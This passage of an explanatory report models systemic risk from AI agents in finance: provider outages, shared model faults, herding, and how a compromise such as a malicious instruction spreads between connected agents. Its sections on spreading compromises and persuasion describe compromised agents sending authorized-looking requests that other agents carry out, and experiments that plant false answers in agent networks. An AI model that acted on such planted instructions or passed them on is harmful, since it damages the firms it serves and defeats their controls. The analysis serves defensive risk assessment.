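The models also require a lot of foresight. El Kaissi's banks know the whole network and one another's costs, although regulators often have to guess who has lent to whom. Goldstein and Pauzner's depositors have to work out what other depositors expect others to do. Small changes to the rules can reverse the best choice. In a run, waiting is dangerous because early withdrawals use up the money. But Banerjee and colleagues point out that if a bankrupt firm pays nothing until a final date, its creditors do best to let it delay its payments until then.

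These difficulties are a reason to use simple rules. If a researcher with a powerful computer can't find a bank's best choice, the bank's staff probably can't find it in an afternoon either. They are more likely to follow internal limits and habits, which a fixed rule may describe better than an optimal response would. A fixed rule is also quick to compute, even for thousands of banks.

El Kaissi's model further supports using rules, because the best choice is a rule with only two numbers, h and v. But those numbers depend on the cost of delay. In the four-bank example, raising one dealer's interest charge for late payment from 0.01 percent to just over 0.0114 percent eliminates the freeze. An analyst who kept h and v fixed would miss this effect.

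It is also hard to estimate v from ordinary payment records. On a day when every payment arrives, v has no effect on what a bank does. Two banks with identical records from a calm year could react very differently to the first missed payment.

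## Modeling AI outages, spreading compromises and shared faults

AI agents at many firms can fail together in three main ways. A provider can go offline, which stops every agent that depends on it. A compromise, such as a malicious instruction, can pass from one connected agent to another. A fault in a foundation model can appear in every agent built on it, even if the agents keep running and have no contact with each other.

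A network map can trace outages and spreading compromises because both travel along links. A shared fault is already present in every affected agent when the trouble starts, so the map can only show which agents have it.

| Failure | What the map has to show | What the analyst has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Which firms use which provider | How long the outage lasts and who has a fallback |
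| Spreading compromise | Which agents can reach which others | The chance that a connection passes it on |
| Shared fault | Which agents run on the model | How likely the fault is and what it costs each agent |

As with bank failures, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether a common cause or a chain reaction caused the damage. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, warn that more data on total losses would not settle the question. An analyst would need something closer to an experiment, such as varying which agents can contact each other.

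### Outages on a two-layer map

To model outages, an analyst can use a network with one layer of firms and another of technology providers. Links between the layers show which firms use which providers. Links among firms are the usual debts and payments, and links among providers show which providers rely on one another.

Suppose ten banks buy AI agents from three vendors. Vendor P serves four of the banks, and vendors Q and R serve three each. P and Q both build on foundation model M, while R builds on model N. If P fails, four banks lose their agents, but if M fails, seven do.

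The map also shows how concentrated the dependence is. One common measure is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, which equals 1 if everyone uses the same provider. The index is 0.34 for the vendors (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²) but 0.58 for the models (0.7² + 0.3²), so a map that included only the vendors would make the banks look much less dependent on a single provider than they are.

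The analyst can map the links between firms and providers using the EU registers described earlier. Supervisors collected these in April and May 2025, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*. Not every provider on such a map matters to the whole system. BaFin, the German financial regulator, notes that if a provider serves only one banking group, its failure would affect only that group.

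The registers are less complete further up the supply chain, and the risks there are harder to see. Reed, Austria and colleagues point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that companies in the chain may keep what they know about risks confidential. Some risks arise only from how different companies' components interact, so nobody may know about them until the bank starts using the system.

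To estimate the effect of an outage, the analyst also needs to know about fallbacks. Suppose that of the seven banks that rely on M, two can do the work by hand, three can switch to N within an hour, and two have no fallback. The three banks that already use N have no fallback either. The number of banks that cannot operate then depends on how much extra work N can handle:

| Time since M failed | N can take all three banks | N has room for one | N overloads and fails |
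|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 hours | 2 | 4 | 8 |

In the last column, the fallback spreads the outage to three banks that had no connection to M. An analyst who recorded only whether each bank had a fallback would expect two banks, not eight, to be out of action after two hours.

The stopped banks then become the starting shock in the layer of firms, where their missing payments can leave others short of money. The effect depends on when the outage happens as well as how long it lasts. A two-hour outage in the morning may only delay payments, while the same outage just before the payment system closes could cause missed deadlines. Technology incidents often start outside the affected firm. Providers were the source of 29 percent of the 3,386 major incidents that EU financial firms reported for 2025, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*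 (2026).

### How a compromise spreads between agents

Agents can pass on a compromise if they share tools, files or login details. The key quantity is the branching ratio, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, it is

β = c × q

where c is the average number of connections per agent and q is the chance that a connection passes on the compromise. If agents have 10 connections on average and each passes on the compromise 8 percent of the time, the branching ratio is 0.8. One compromised agent then leads to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on. The total is about five agents on average, even if there are a million of them.

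Above 1, the compromise can reach a large share of all agents. Nagaraj and Lee calculate this share, S, with a standard result from the study of epidemics:

S = 1 − e^(−β × S)

The formula comes from calculating an agent's chance of escaping compromise. If a share S of agents is compromised, an agent has on average β × S connections that would pass the compromise on to it. When connections are random, the chance of having no such connections is e^(−β × S). This chance must equal 1 − S, the share of agents that escape.

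| Branching ratio | Share of agents that a large outbreak reaches |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | No large outbreak |
| 1.2 | 31 percent |
| 1.6 | 64 percent |
| 2.0 | 80 percent |

These figures apply only if the outbreak takes off. When it starts with one random agent, the chance that it takes off is also S. At a branching ratio of 1.2, a large outbreak therefore occurs 31 percent of the time, and the average reach is about 10 percent of agents.

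Separating agents into groups that cannot reach each other confines an outbreak to the group where it starts. If an outbreak could reach a share S of the agents in a single group, splitting them into m equal groups limits it to S/m of all agents. At a branching ratio of 2, this limit is 80 percent with one group, 20 percent with four and 5 percent with sixteen. The calculation assumes that agents keep the same number of connections, all within their own group. If a firm created four groups just by cutting the connections between them, agents would lose about three quarters of their connections. The branching ratio would drop from 2 to 0.5, and no large outbreak could occur.

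The S/m limit holds for a single starting point. An attacker who compromised agents in all sixteen groups could still reach 80 percent of the total.

Using different models lowers q, since a compromise that works on one model may fail on another. Suppose each agent has 10 connections and the compromise passes between agents on the same model 20 percent of the time, so the branching ratio is 2. If half the agents switch to a second model and the compromise never passes between models, the ratio drops to 1, and a large outbreak is no longer possible. But if the compromise passes between models 10 percent of the time, the ratio is 1.5, and an outbreak could still reach 58 percent of agents.

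### When agents can also persuade each other

Agents that can message each other have a second way to spread harm. A compromised agent can send another agent a request that looks authorized. The other agent then carries it out with its own legitimate permissions, even though it hasn't been compromised itself.

Nagaraj and Lee give persuasion its own branching ratio. In their example, it is 0.4 and the technical ratio is 0.8. Outbreaks would die out if they spread by either route alone, but the combined ratio is 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches about 31 percent of agents. A firm that tested only its technical connections would wrongly conclude that such an outbreak was impossible.

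Adding the two ratios assumes that a persuaded agent then spreads the harm by both routes, as a technically compromised one does. If a persuaded agent can only persuade others, whether a large outbreak is possible depends on the larger of the two ratios. That is 0.8 here, so the outbreak would die out after about eight agents on average. Nagaraj and Lee think their assumption usually holds when agents share a workspace, since the harmful action is often to write something that other agents will read. They recommend the sum as the more cautious test.

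They also assume that the two kinds of connection are independent, although agents that share tools are often the ones that talk to each other. Overlapping connections would make an outbreak less likely, but concentrating both kinds on the same few agents could make one more likely.

Controls on one route may do little to stop spread through the other. If a firm separates its technical systems but lets all its agents message each other, the S/m limit no longer holds once the persuasion ratio alone exceeds 1. To reduce persuasion, the firm could limit which agents can message each other, or help agents distinguish their owner's instructions from text from other agents. Using different models may help less against persuasion than against technical compromises, because a convincing request might work on all of them.

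### Experiments with connected agents

The branching formula assumes that connections are random and that each one passes on a compromise with the same probability. Several experiments from 2026 show what happens when these assumptions hold or fail.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, tested the effect of adding links. They asked six copies of the model grok-4.3 to answer 36 two-choice questions about fictional situations and planted a false answer with one copy. They gave each copy its own evidence with a stated reliability and varied how many other copies it was linked to.

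| Links per agent | Neighbors that accepted the false answer | Share of exposed neighbors that accepted it | Share of the other five agents eventually reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | One third | 20 percent |
| 4 | 1.33 | One third | 33 percent |
| 5 | 1.67 | One third | 33 percent |

The last column covers only the 12 questions for which the researchers let the error spread until it stopped. More links exposed more neighbors, but the chance that each one accepted the error stayed the same, as the formula assumes, largely because of the experiment's design. In all 420 decisions, the agents trusted whichever source had the higher stated reliability, and only two of the six agents had evidence weaker than the false report. The experiment shows how exposure grows with the number of links, but it doesn't measure how gullible agents normally are. With four or more links, the error stopped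 because it had already reached every agent with weak evidence.

The result would change if each agent had a fixed number of messages to divide among its neighbors. Niu and colleagues prove that, in a population of similar agents, adding links would then leave the branching ratio unchanged because each link would carry fewer messages. An analyst therefore needs to know how many messages agents send as well as whom they can reach.

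Some networks also have hubs, which the formula leaves out. Suppose nine in ten agents have 5 connections and the rest have 55. The average is still 10, so with a transmission chance of 8 percent the simple formula gives a branching ratio of 0.8. But because a hub has more connections, a compromise is far more likely to reach it, and it then exposes many others. Allowing for this raises the ratio to about 2.5.

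In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in six software frameworks for building teams of agents. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source and tracked how many agents relied on it. The error reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, including some where an agent was assigned to review the others' work. It spread step by step when the agents worked in a chain, and within three steps when they all shared their messages.

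In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, the infection rate was 100 percent when the error started with the coordinator, but only 9.7 and 15.9 percent when it started with another agent. The coordinator passes any error it accepts to the whole team, so it can protect the team by rejecting the error.

Hubs also make an existing consensus among agents easier to overturn. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same one of two words. The researchers based the agents' choices on response probabilities from four AI models. In networks of 10,000 agents that had settled on one word, they added a minority that always used the other.

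On the network with the largest hubs, changing everyone's choice typically took a minority of 3 percent of agents if they occupied the hubs, 16 percent if they were placed at random, and 35 percent if they had the fewest connections. Hubs were always the most effective position, but other results depended on the language model. For agents based on GPT-4o and Phi-4, networks with few links per agent were easier to tip than networks where any two agents could meet, while for Llama the reverse could be true.

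The assumption that each link has a fixed chance of passing something on also sometimes fails. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared it, the agent shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post.

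An analyst who used one average response for all agents would get the spread badly wrong. When Baumann and Starnini applied this method to the network with hubs, it predicted that a tiny group could start a cascade reaching most agents. In the full simulation, 6 to 15 percent of agents had to start a cascade for it to reach half the network. Predictions came close to the simulations once they measured responses separately for agents with different numbers of contacts. These agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two counts, so agents in real use would probably be harder to predict.

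In teams that work on a shared task, agents may correct an error or change it as they pass it on. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) estimates each agent's effect on an error by comparing matched runs with and without the error, then combines the estimates to predict the error in the final answer.

### Faults that every copy of a model shares

A shared fault is a common shock. If a model misreads a new format for payment dates, agents running on it at a hundred banks may all pay on the wrong day, even if they have never exchanged a message.

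Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more agents does not spread this risk. In their model, each agent has ordinary losses that are independent of the others' losses and average μ. With probability p, a shared fault also costs every agent M. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent approaches

M × p / w + μ

where w is the share of worst cases that the analyst looks at. The formula holds as long as p is no larger than w.

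Suppose the shared fault has a 2 percent chance of occurring in each period and adds 10 to each agent's loss, while ordinary losses average 1. With thousands of agents, the ordinary losses almost exactly average out. In 100 typical periods, the average loss per agent is 11 in the two periods with the fault and 1 in the other 98, so the mean is 1.2. The worst 5 percent of periods are the two with the fault and three without it. The expected shortfall is (2 × 11 + 3 × 1) / 5 = 5, and adding more agents doesn't reduce it. Without the shared fault, it would fall toward 1 as agents were added.

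Using several models can reduce this risk if their faults are independent. The table divides the agents equally among them and keeps the other numbers the same:

| Number of models | Average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases | Average loss in the worst 2 percent of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

Adding a second model does not reduce the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. Each fault harms half as many agents, but faults are almost twice as common, and all of them still fall within that 5 percent. The second model does nearly halve the average loss in the worst 2 percent, but a regulator who looked only at the 5 percent column would miss this benefit.

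If faults tend to arrive with updates, a firm can also give each update to a few agents first. If it starts with a tenth of its agents and catches the fault before updating the rest, the expected shortfall falls from 5 to 1.4.

Having agents check each other's work is a weaker defense. Niu and colleagues calculate that if each agent is right 65 percent of the time, an agent needs to compare answers with 16 others for a majority vote to be right 90 percent of the time. But the calculation assumes the agents make independent mistakes. If they share the fault that caused the error, they may all approve the wrong answer.

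Human review may also come too late. A bank can correct a wrong entry in its accounts, but it may not be able to recover a payment that is already final. Nagaraj and Lee show that when the harm from an action can't be undone, only two measures reduce the shared part of the risk in their basic model: preventing agents from taking the action, or reducing the share of agents exposed to the fault.

The parameters in all these examples are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee stress that the probability of a shared fault is especially hard to estimate, because there may have been only one such event so far, or none. The expected shortfall depends heavily on this probability. It rises from 5 to 9 if the probability is 4 percent instead of 2, while the mean loss rises only from 1.2 to 1.4.

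## Modeling AI agents that change strategy together

Agents built on one foundation model can change strategy together even when the model has no fault, because they weigh the same news similarly. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) describes how this could happen among small investors when a central AI system turns varied information into similar answers, making their beliefs more alike and their trades more correlated.

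An agent may also sell because it expects other agents to sell. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this deliberate matching from the similarity that AI models show even when they are not trying to match. It reports both in experiments with copies of a model that could not communicate with each other.

### A market with no links

Suppose ten funds each own shares worth 100 in the same company. Seven use trading agents built on model M, and three use agents built on model N. The funds have no debts to one another, and their agents exchange no messages. The company then announces that its finance chief is leaving. The agents built on M take this as a sign of trouble and each sell half of their fund's shares, while the agents built on N do nothing.

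The seven funds sell 350 in total. If every 10 sold lowers the price by 0.1 percent, as in the earlier fire-sale example, the price falls by 3.5 percent. Each seller loses about 2.6, because it sells some shares before the price reaches the bottom. The three funds that do nothing lose 3.5 each.

A map of debts and payments has no links here, so a contagion model predicts no losses. Adding the funds' shared holdings to the map does not help, because the selling rules in earlier sections start with a loss, and nobody had lost anything when the agents began to sell. The analyst could enter the sale of 350 as the starting shock, but that would assume what the model is supposed to predict.

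The shared model makes it much more likely that all the funds will sell at once. Suppose the news is so ambiguous that each fund is as likely to buy 50 as to sell 50. If seven managers decide independently, they will all sell only once in 128 times, whereas seven agents that always agree will all sell half the time. Real agents on the same model have different instructions and portfolios, so they won't always agree, and the true figure would lie somewhere in between.

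Lower share prices may later undo some of the damage by attracting buyers. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found a similar correction in a simulated freight market. AI agents crowded onto the same carriers at first, but limited capacity and changing prices then pushed some of them elsewhere. Crowding was worst at the start and settled at 2.4 times the level that random choices would produce. A later correction does little to help a fund that has to sell when crowding is at its worst.

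### Adding the shared model to the map

Adding M as a node linked to the seven funds that use it, as an analyst would for an outage, shows which funds might act together. But if the analyst then makes M fail, the seven agents stop trading in the calculation, whereas in the example M is working and its agents are selling.

The new links are also a poor guide to who loses money, since the three funds with no link to M lose the most. Those funds might even sell too, because agents on different models can reach the same conclusion. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models behaved more alike, whether or not they came from the same company.

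The node also looks the same on the map whether the agents will calm a market or disrupt it. Ross and colleagues replaced random traders in a simulated market with AI agents. When the agents had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the share's true value. The researchers then gave every agent commentary falsely claiming that the fair value on its screen was 25 to 30 percent too high. In markets made up entirely of AI agents, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times those in a market of random traders.

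Timing is also missing. If each of the seven funds sold on a different day and buyers restored the price each night, the price would never fall by more than 0.5 percent. VoxEU's *AI financial crises* warns that stress could now unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks, but also argues that AI might stabilize the system in some circumstances.

An analyst can fill these gaps with a response rule, such as agents on M selling half their shares within ten minutes of bad news. That rule would then produce the result, and the node would only determine which agents the rule applies to. A rule with fixed numbers would still leave out the possibility that agents follow one another more closely in a crisis.

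### When agents follow one another

Nagaraj and Lee model this with a single number, the responsiveness λ. It measures how strongly an agent's action follows the average action of the others, and lies between 0 and 1. They measure actions by the losses they cause:

agent's loss = own loss + λ × average loss of the others

An agent's own loss is what it would lose if it ignored the others. Averaging over all the agents gives

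average loss = average own loss / (1 − λ)

If λ is 0.5 and every agent's own loss rises by 1, each agent adds 0.5 in response to the others, then another 0.25 in response to that, and so on. The total increase is 2 per agent.

This multiplier also applies to a common shock. In the previous section's example of a shared fault, the expected shortfall in the worst 5 percent of cases was 5. With λ at 0.5, it would be 10.

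Without a common shock, a fixed λ raises the average loss but creates no common risk. Suppose each agent's own losses average 1 and are independent of the others'. With thousands of agents and λ at 0.5, the average loss is very close to 2 in every period. The worst periods are barely worse than the rest, because the agents' own losses average out before the multiplier applies.

This changes if λ rises in a crisis. Suppose λ is 0.2 in calm periods and 0.6 under stress, and each period has a 2 percent chance of stress. The average loss is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 in calm periods and 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 under stress. In 100 typical periods, the worst five are the two stressed ones and three calm ones, so the expected shortfall is (2 × 2.5 + 3 × 1.25) / 5 = 1.75, compared with a mean loss of 1.275.

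| Responsiveness | Average loss in calm | Average loss under stress | Mean loss | Expected shortfall, worst 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Always 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2, rising to 0.4 under stress | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.26 | 1.42 |
| 0.2, rising to 0.6 under stress | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.275 | 1.75 |

Agents that always follow one another closely have the largest losses, but those losses are predictable. The common risk comes from the difference between how closely agents follow one another in calm periods and under stress. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this risk arises even if every agent runs on a different model and no two agents share a tool or a set of instructions. In their model, stress causes no losses directly and only makes the agents pay more attention to one another.

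Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ a conjecture, and no experiment has tested it. An agent would plausibly rely more on others when it has little time or its own evidence is weak. Their result also requires ordinary losses to average above zero. If the agents' own trades cancel out, with as many buying as selling, the multiplier is applied to zero and a rise in λ has no effect.

The model also assumes that agents respond in proportion to the selling they see. This rules out tipping points, where an agent might ignore the first five sellers and sell everything when it notices the sixth. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, instead let AI systems choose between running and staying after a shock. As in the bank runs discussed earlier, they may all choose to run. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI makes crises faster and more severe.

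### A simulation of AI-managed wealth

Agents can also follow one another indirectly, by reacting to prices that other agents have moved. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates this in a market where AI agents manage many clients' savings. The simulated agents are sets of equations, not language models. Each one forms views on 20 large American companies, tilts its client's portfolio toward the shares it favors and checks the client's risk every day. Half of the agents cut their shareholdings when the market becomes too volatile. Thirty percent halve the client's holdings once the portfolio has fallen 15 percent from its peak.

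Kohli first calculated how many independent investors the agents' views amount to. As the number of clients grows, the answer approaches

independent investors = 1 / [ (1 − u) × (r + (1 − r) × H) ]

Here u is the share of the variation in agents' views that is unique to each client, r is the share of the rest that all models have in common, and H is the Herfindahl index of the models' market shares. Kohli assumed a u of 0.4 and took an r of 0.48 from Ross and colleagues. Kohli based an H of 0.66 on worldwide chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 percent.

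With these numbers, millions of clients amount to about 2.0 independent investors. If the clients were spread over very many equally popular models, H would fall to almost zero, but they would still amount to only 3.5 independent investors because the models interpret the news in similar ways. Agents that share one model can be even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten such agents had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

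Kohli also derived a multiplier for synchronized selling:

total price fall = initial fall / (1 − κ)

κ is the further fall that results when agents sell in response to a fall of 1. If it is 0.5, the initial fall doubles, and if it is 0.8, the fall grows fivefold. At 1 or above, the selling would feed on itself without limit. κ grows with the agents' share of the market and with the share of agents that follow the selling rule. The formula looks like Nagaraj and Lee's, but these agents react only to prices, so a measure of how often they copy one another's messages would miss the effect.

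In the full simulation, each additional sale lowers the price by less than the one before, so the selling dies out. The multiplier mattered little there. Most of the market-wide selling came from agents reacting at the same moment to the same rise in volatility, and only a small part came from agents reacting to the price falls they had caused. This depends on buyers staying in the market. When Kohli assumed that buyers retreated sharply in turbulent markets, the selling grew without limit in one of three simulated economies.

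Kohli measured the danger by looking at the five-day falls the agents caused and taking the size that only the worst 1 percent of periods exceeded. It was 0.6 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.4 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.2 percent when they managed 15 percent. Ordinary volatility barely changed, so a supervisor watching only volatility would have noticed almost nothing. The falls were roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client only once a month.

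Kohli also used this simulation to test directly whether adding the shared model to the map improves forecasts. He generated 240 economies with different numbers of models, market shares and selling rules, and used the first half of each one's history to forecast the worst selling in the second half. The concentration of model providers did not help forecast it. An index based on the agents' total net trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56 percent of the variation.

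The concentration of users did matter when one model went wrong. Kohli made every agent that used one particular model too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05 percent when that model had about 80 percent of the users, but by only 0.19 percent when it was one of ten equally popular models. So the shared-model node is useful for estimating the damage from one model's error, even though it did not help to forecast market-wide selling.

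Kohli argues that agents' views mostly move money between shares. An agent that likes one company buys its shares and sells another's, so similar views cause crowding in individual shares without much effect on the market as a whole. But the risk rules make many agents reduce all their shareholdings at once.

This result partly reflects how Kohli built the simulation. The agents' views can only tilt a portfolio around a long-term plan. A real agent with more freedom might advise every client to leave the stock market, and a shared model could then cause the kind of selling that risk rules cause in the simulation. The finding that automation matters more than concentration therefore applies best to agents with little control over how much their clients hold in shares.

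Kohli also replayed past crises with AI agents managing 10 percent of the market. In the 2020 crash, they deepened the fall in these 20 companies' shares by about 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 and 2022 they did not make the lowest point any lower, because they sold early and had started buying again before the market bottomed out. These agents are therefore most dangerous in sudden crashes. There is no record of how real AI agents trade in such a crash, and the simulation leaves out professional traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them.

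### Comparing the remedies

The two models recommend different remedies, because agents follow one another directly in one and react to prices in the other.

| Remedy | Expected shortfall in the example where λ rises to 0.6 | Change in the worst market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Stays at 1.75 | About 0 percent |
| Ten separate environments | Falls to 1.42 | Not tested |
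| Spreading sales over five or ten days | Not in the model | −24 or −36 percent |
| Varied risk rules | Not in the model | −52 percent |
| Keeping λ at or below 0.4 under stress | Falls to 1.42 | Not in the model |

The most common suggestion is to use different models. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system with 21 portfolio-building agents, warns that a shared model could turn apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". It recommends drawing the agents from several models and adding conventional optimization programs that do not depend on a language model. This protects against an error in one model, but it does less against views that most models share and nothing against agents that follow one another. In Kohli's simulation, adding random noise to each agent's views increased trading costs without reducing market-wide selling.

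With separate environments, agents respond only to others in their own group, and each group has its own periods of stress. In the example, two groups leave the expected shortfall at 1.75, ten reduce it to 1.42 and a hundred reduce it to 1.32, against a mean of 1.275. The reduction is slow because the excess over the mean eventually shrinks only with the square root of the number of groups. The reduction also depends on the groups coming under stress independently, which is unlikely in a market-wide panic.

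Changes to automated trading reduced the worst market-wide selling the most in Kohli's simulation. The best combination spread sales over five days, varied the risk rules and capped the agents' total trading on days of heavy selling. It reduced the worst selling by 63 percent with no measurable cost to clients. Varying the settings worked best for rules that react to volatility, while spreading out sales worked best for rules that react to losses.

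However, all the agents in the simulation slow down together. A firm that spread out its sales while its competitors sold immediately would get worse prices, so firms may not slow down unless a regulator requires all of them to.

The authorities could also change what agents expect. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* proposes automated crisis facilities and direct links between the authorities' AI systems and those of private firms. If agents expected help to arrive within minutes, they might have less reason to run, much as deposit insurance reassures savers.

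If λ does rise under stress, limiting deference is the most direct remedy. An operator could instruct agents to give other agents' actions no more weight in a crisis than on a normal day. In the example, keeping λ at or below 0.4 achieves as much as creating ten independent environments. But this limit would not have stopped the seven funds that sold after the finance chief's departure, because their agents never looked at the others' actions.

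## Measuring how alike AI agents respond

The examples in the previous section used assumed values for how closely agents follow one another and how often copies of a model agree. An analyst can measure both by giving AI agents the same financial decision many times and recording what they do. Researchers have run several such experiments since 2025, though they measured different things.

### Errors, beliefs and actions

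Two agents share an error if they get the same thing wrong in the same way, such as reading a company's debt as €10 million instead of €100 million. They share a belief if they expect the same thing, such as a wave of withdrawals from a fund. They share an action if they do the same thing, such as withdrawing their money from the fund.

None of these kinds of similarity guarantees the others. Two agents that misread a company's debt in the same way will not both sell its shares if only one of them owns any. Agents can also withdraw from a fund at the same time for different reasons, or because the fund is failing and they are right to leave. Losses in a crisis depend most directly on actions, but errors are the easiest to measure because researchers can use test questions with known answers.

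Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with three datasets covering 349, 71 and 20 models. For the two larger datasets, they measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong. Two related Meta models agreed on 97 percent of these questions. A Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 percent, although the developers have disclosed no direct connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, much as Ross and colleagues found for behavior.

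Some agreement is due to chance. If a question has four options, two models that each pick a wrong one at random will agree a third of the time. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) allowed for this in a study of 37 models and 160 questions that every model got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23 percent of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer to each question. The actual shares were spread roughly evenly between 23 and 100 percent across the questions.

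*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides newer evidence that models tend to make the same errors. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Weaker models can outvote a strong one, but that alone would not explain such a low score. If 15 models were each right only 75 percent of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

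These results are relevant to the risk of a shared fault, and to banks that use several models to check one another. They don't show whether the same models would leave a fund together, because the best time to leave can depend on what other investors do, while a test question has one right answer.

### Leaving a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper, tested a decision of this kind. Their simulated fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can leave early. An investor who leaves gets 1. One who stays gets

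payoff from staying = 2 × θ × (50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W)

W is the number of other investors who leave, and θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. The formula includes 1.25 because the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody leaves but only 0.79 when all 29 others do. Below a θ of 0.5, everyone should leave, and above about 0.77, everyone should stay. In between, everyone leaving and everyone staying are both equilibria, as in a bank run.

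The researchers compared two kinds of AI investor. The first kind, Q-learning agents, started without knowing the rules and learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. The second kind was the language model DeepSeek R1-0528, run as 30 separate copies that each received the same written description and made one decision.

In the basic version, the Q-learning agents always acted together, leaving when θ was below about 0.56 and staying when it was above. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues then added the risk of default by having the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which kept the average return the same. The Q-learning agents then left whenever θ was below roughly 0.85, even though staying was the better choice above 0.77 whatever the others did.

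The cause is a learning pattern called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Whenever an agent stays, it updates its estimate of what staying is worth:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody else leaves. Staying pays 1.6 on average, and leaving always pays 1. If an agent has estimated the payoff from staying accurately, five defaults in a row reduce its estimate from 1.6 to about 0.94. Any particular five rounds have a 1 in 3,125 chance of all being defaults, but such a run is likely over a long training period. Because the estimate is now below 1, the agent leaves and stops collecting the evidence that would correct it. It still tries staying at random, but less often as training continues. Each agent that leaves also lowers the payoff for those who stay, which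 pushes more of them out.

The size of the loss also matters. When investors still got 0.75 in a default and the average return was unchanged, the agents no longer left funds in which staying was clearly better.

Default risk made almost no difference to the language models' choices because their written reasoning used the average payoff. All the copies left weak funds and stayed in strong ones, but they split on funds in the middle range. At a θ of 0.55, staying is better as long as no more than 13 others leave. The copies worked out this limit almost exactly but disagreed about how many would leave. Some stayed because they reasoned that everyone would, since that was best for the group. Those that left had different reasons. Some assumed that most investors would play safe, some treated either choice by the others as equally likely, and some wanted to avoid the worst case.

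Identical copies of the model with identical instructions disagreed even though the researchers had set its randomness to the minimum. This can happen because tiny numerical differences remain between separate runs of a model. When several lines of reasoning are about equally plausible, such a difference can determine which one the model follows.

The researchers then gave each copy its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the true value. Every copy now reasoned the same way, leaving if its estimate was below a cutoff, as Goldstein and Pauzner's depositors do. The theoretical cutoff is about 0.57. When θ was 0.55 and the estimates could be off by up to 0.05, the estimates fell on both sides of the cutoff, and 16 copies left while 14 stayed.

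*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for general readers, says that private signals lead the models "to take the same action". In this example, the signals gave the models the same rule, but they still acted differently. If the estimates could be off by at most 0.01, they would all be below the cutoff, and all 30 copies would leave under the rule. Better information can therefore make agents' actions more alike.

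The wording of the task mattered too. Fewer copies left when the description didn't mention a fund or investors.

A single average cannot show how dangerous such behavior is. If half the agents leave on average, about half might leave every time, or all of them might leave in half of the cases. To tell these apart, the analyst has to repeat the same situation and see how much the result varies:

variance of the share that leaves = p × (1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ]

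Here n is the number of agents, p is the average share of them that leaves, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' actions. With 30 agents and p = 0.5, the standard deviation of the number leaving is 2.7 if ρ = 0, 7.1 if ρ = 0.2, and 15 if ρ = 1. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues ran their language-model test three times, which is too few to estimate ρ.

### Following other traders

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models copy other traders. They had language models repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009. Participants trade an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each participant sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. A trader herds by following the majority of earlier trades regardless of the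 private signal.

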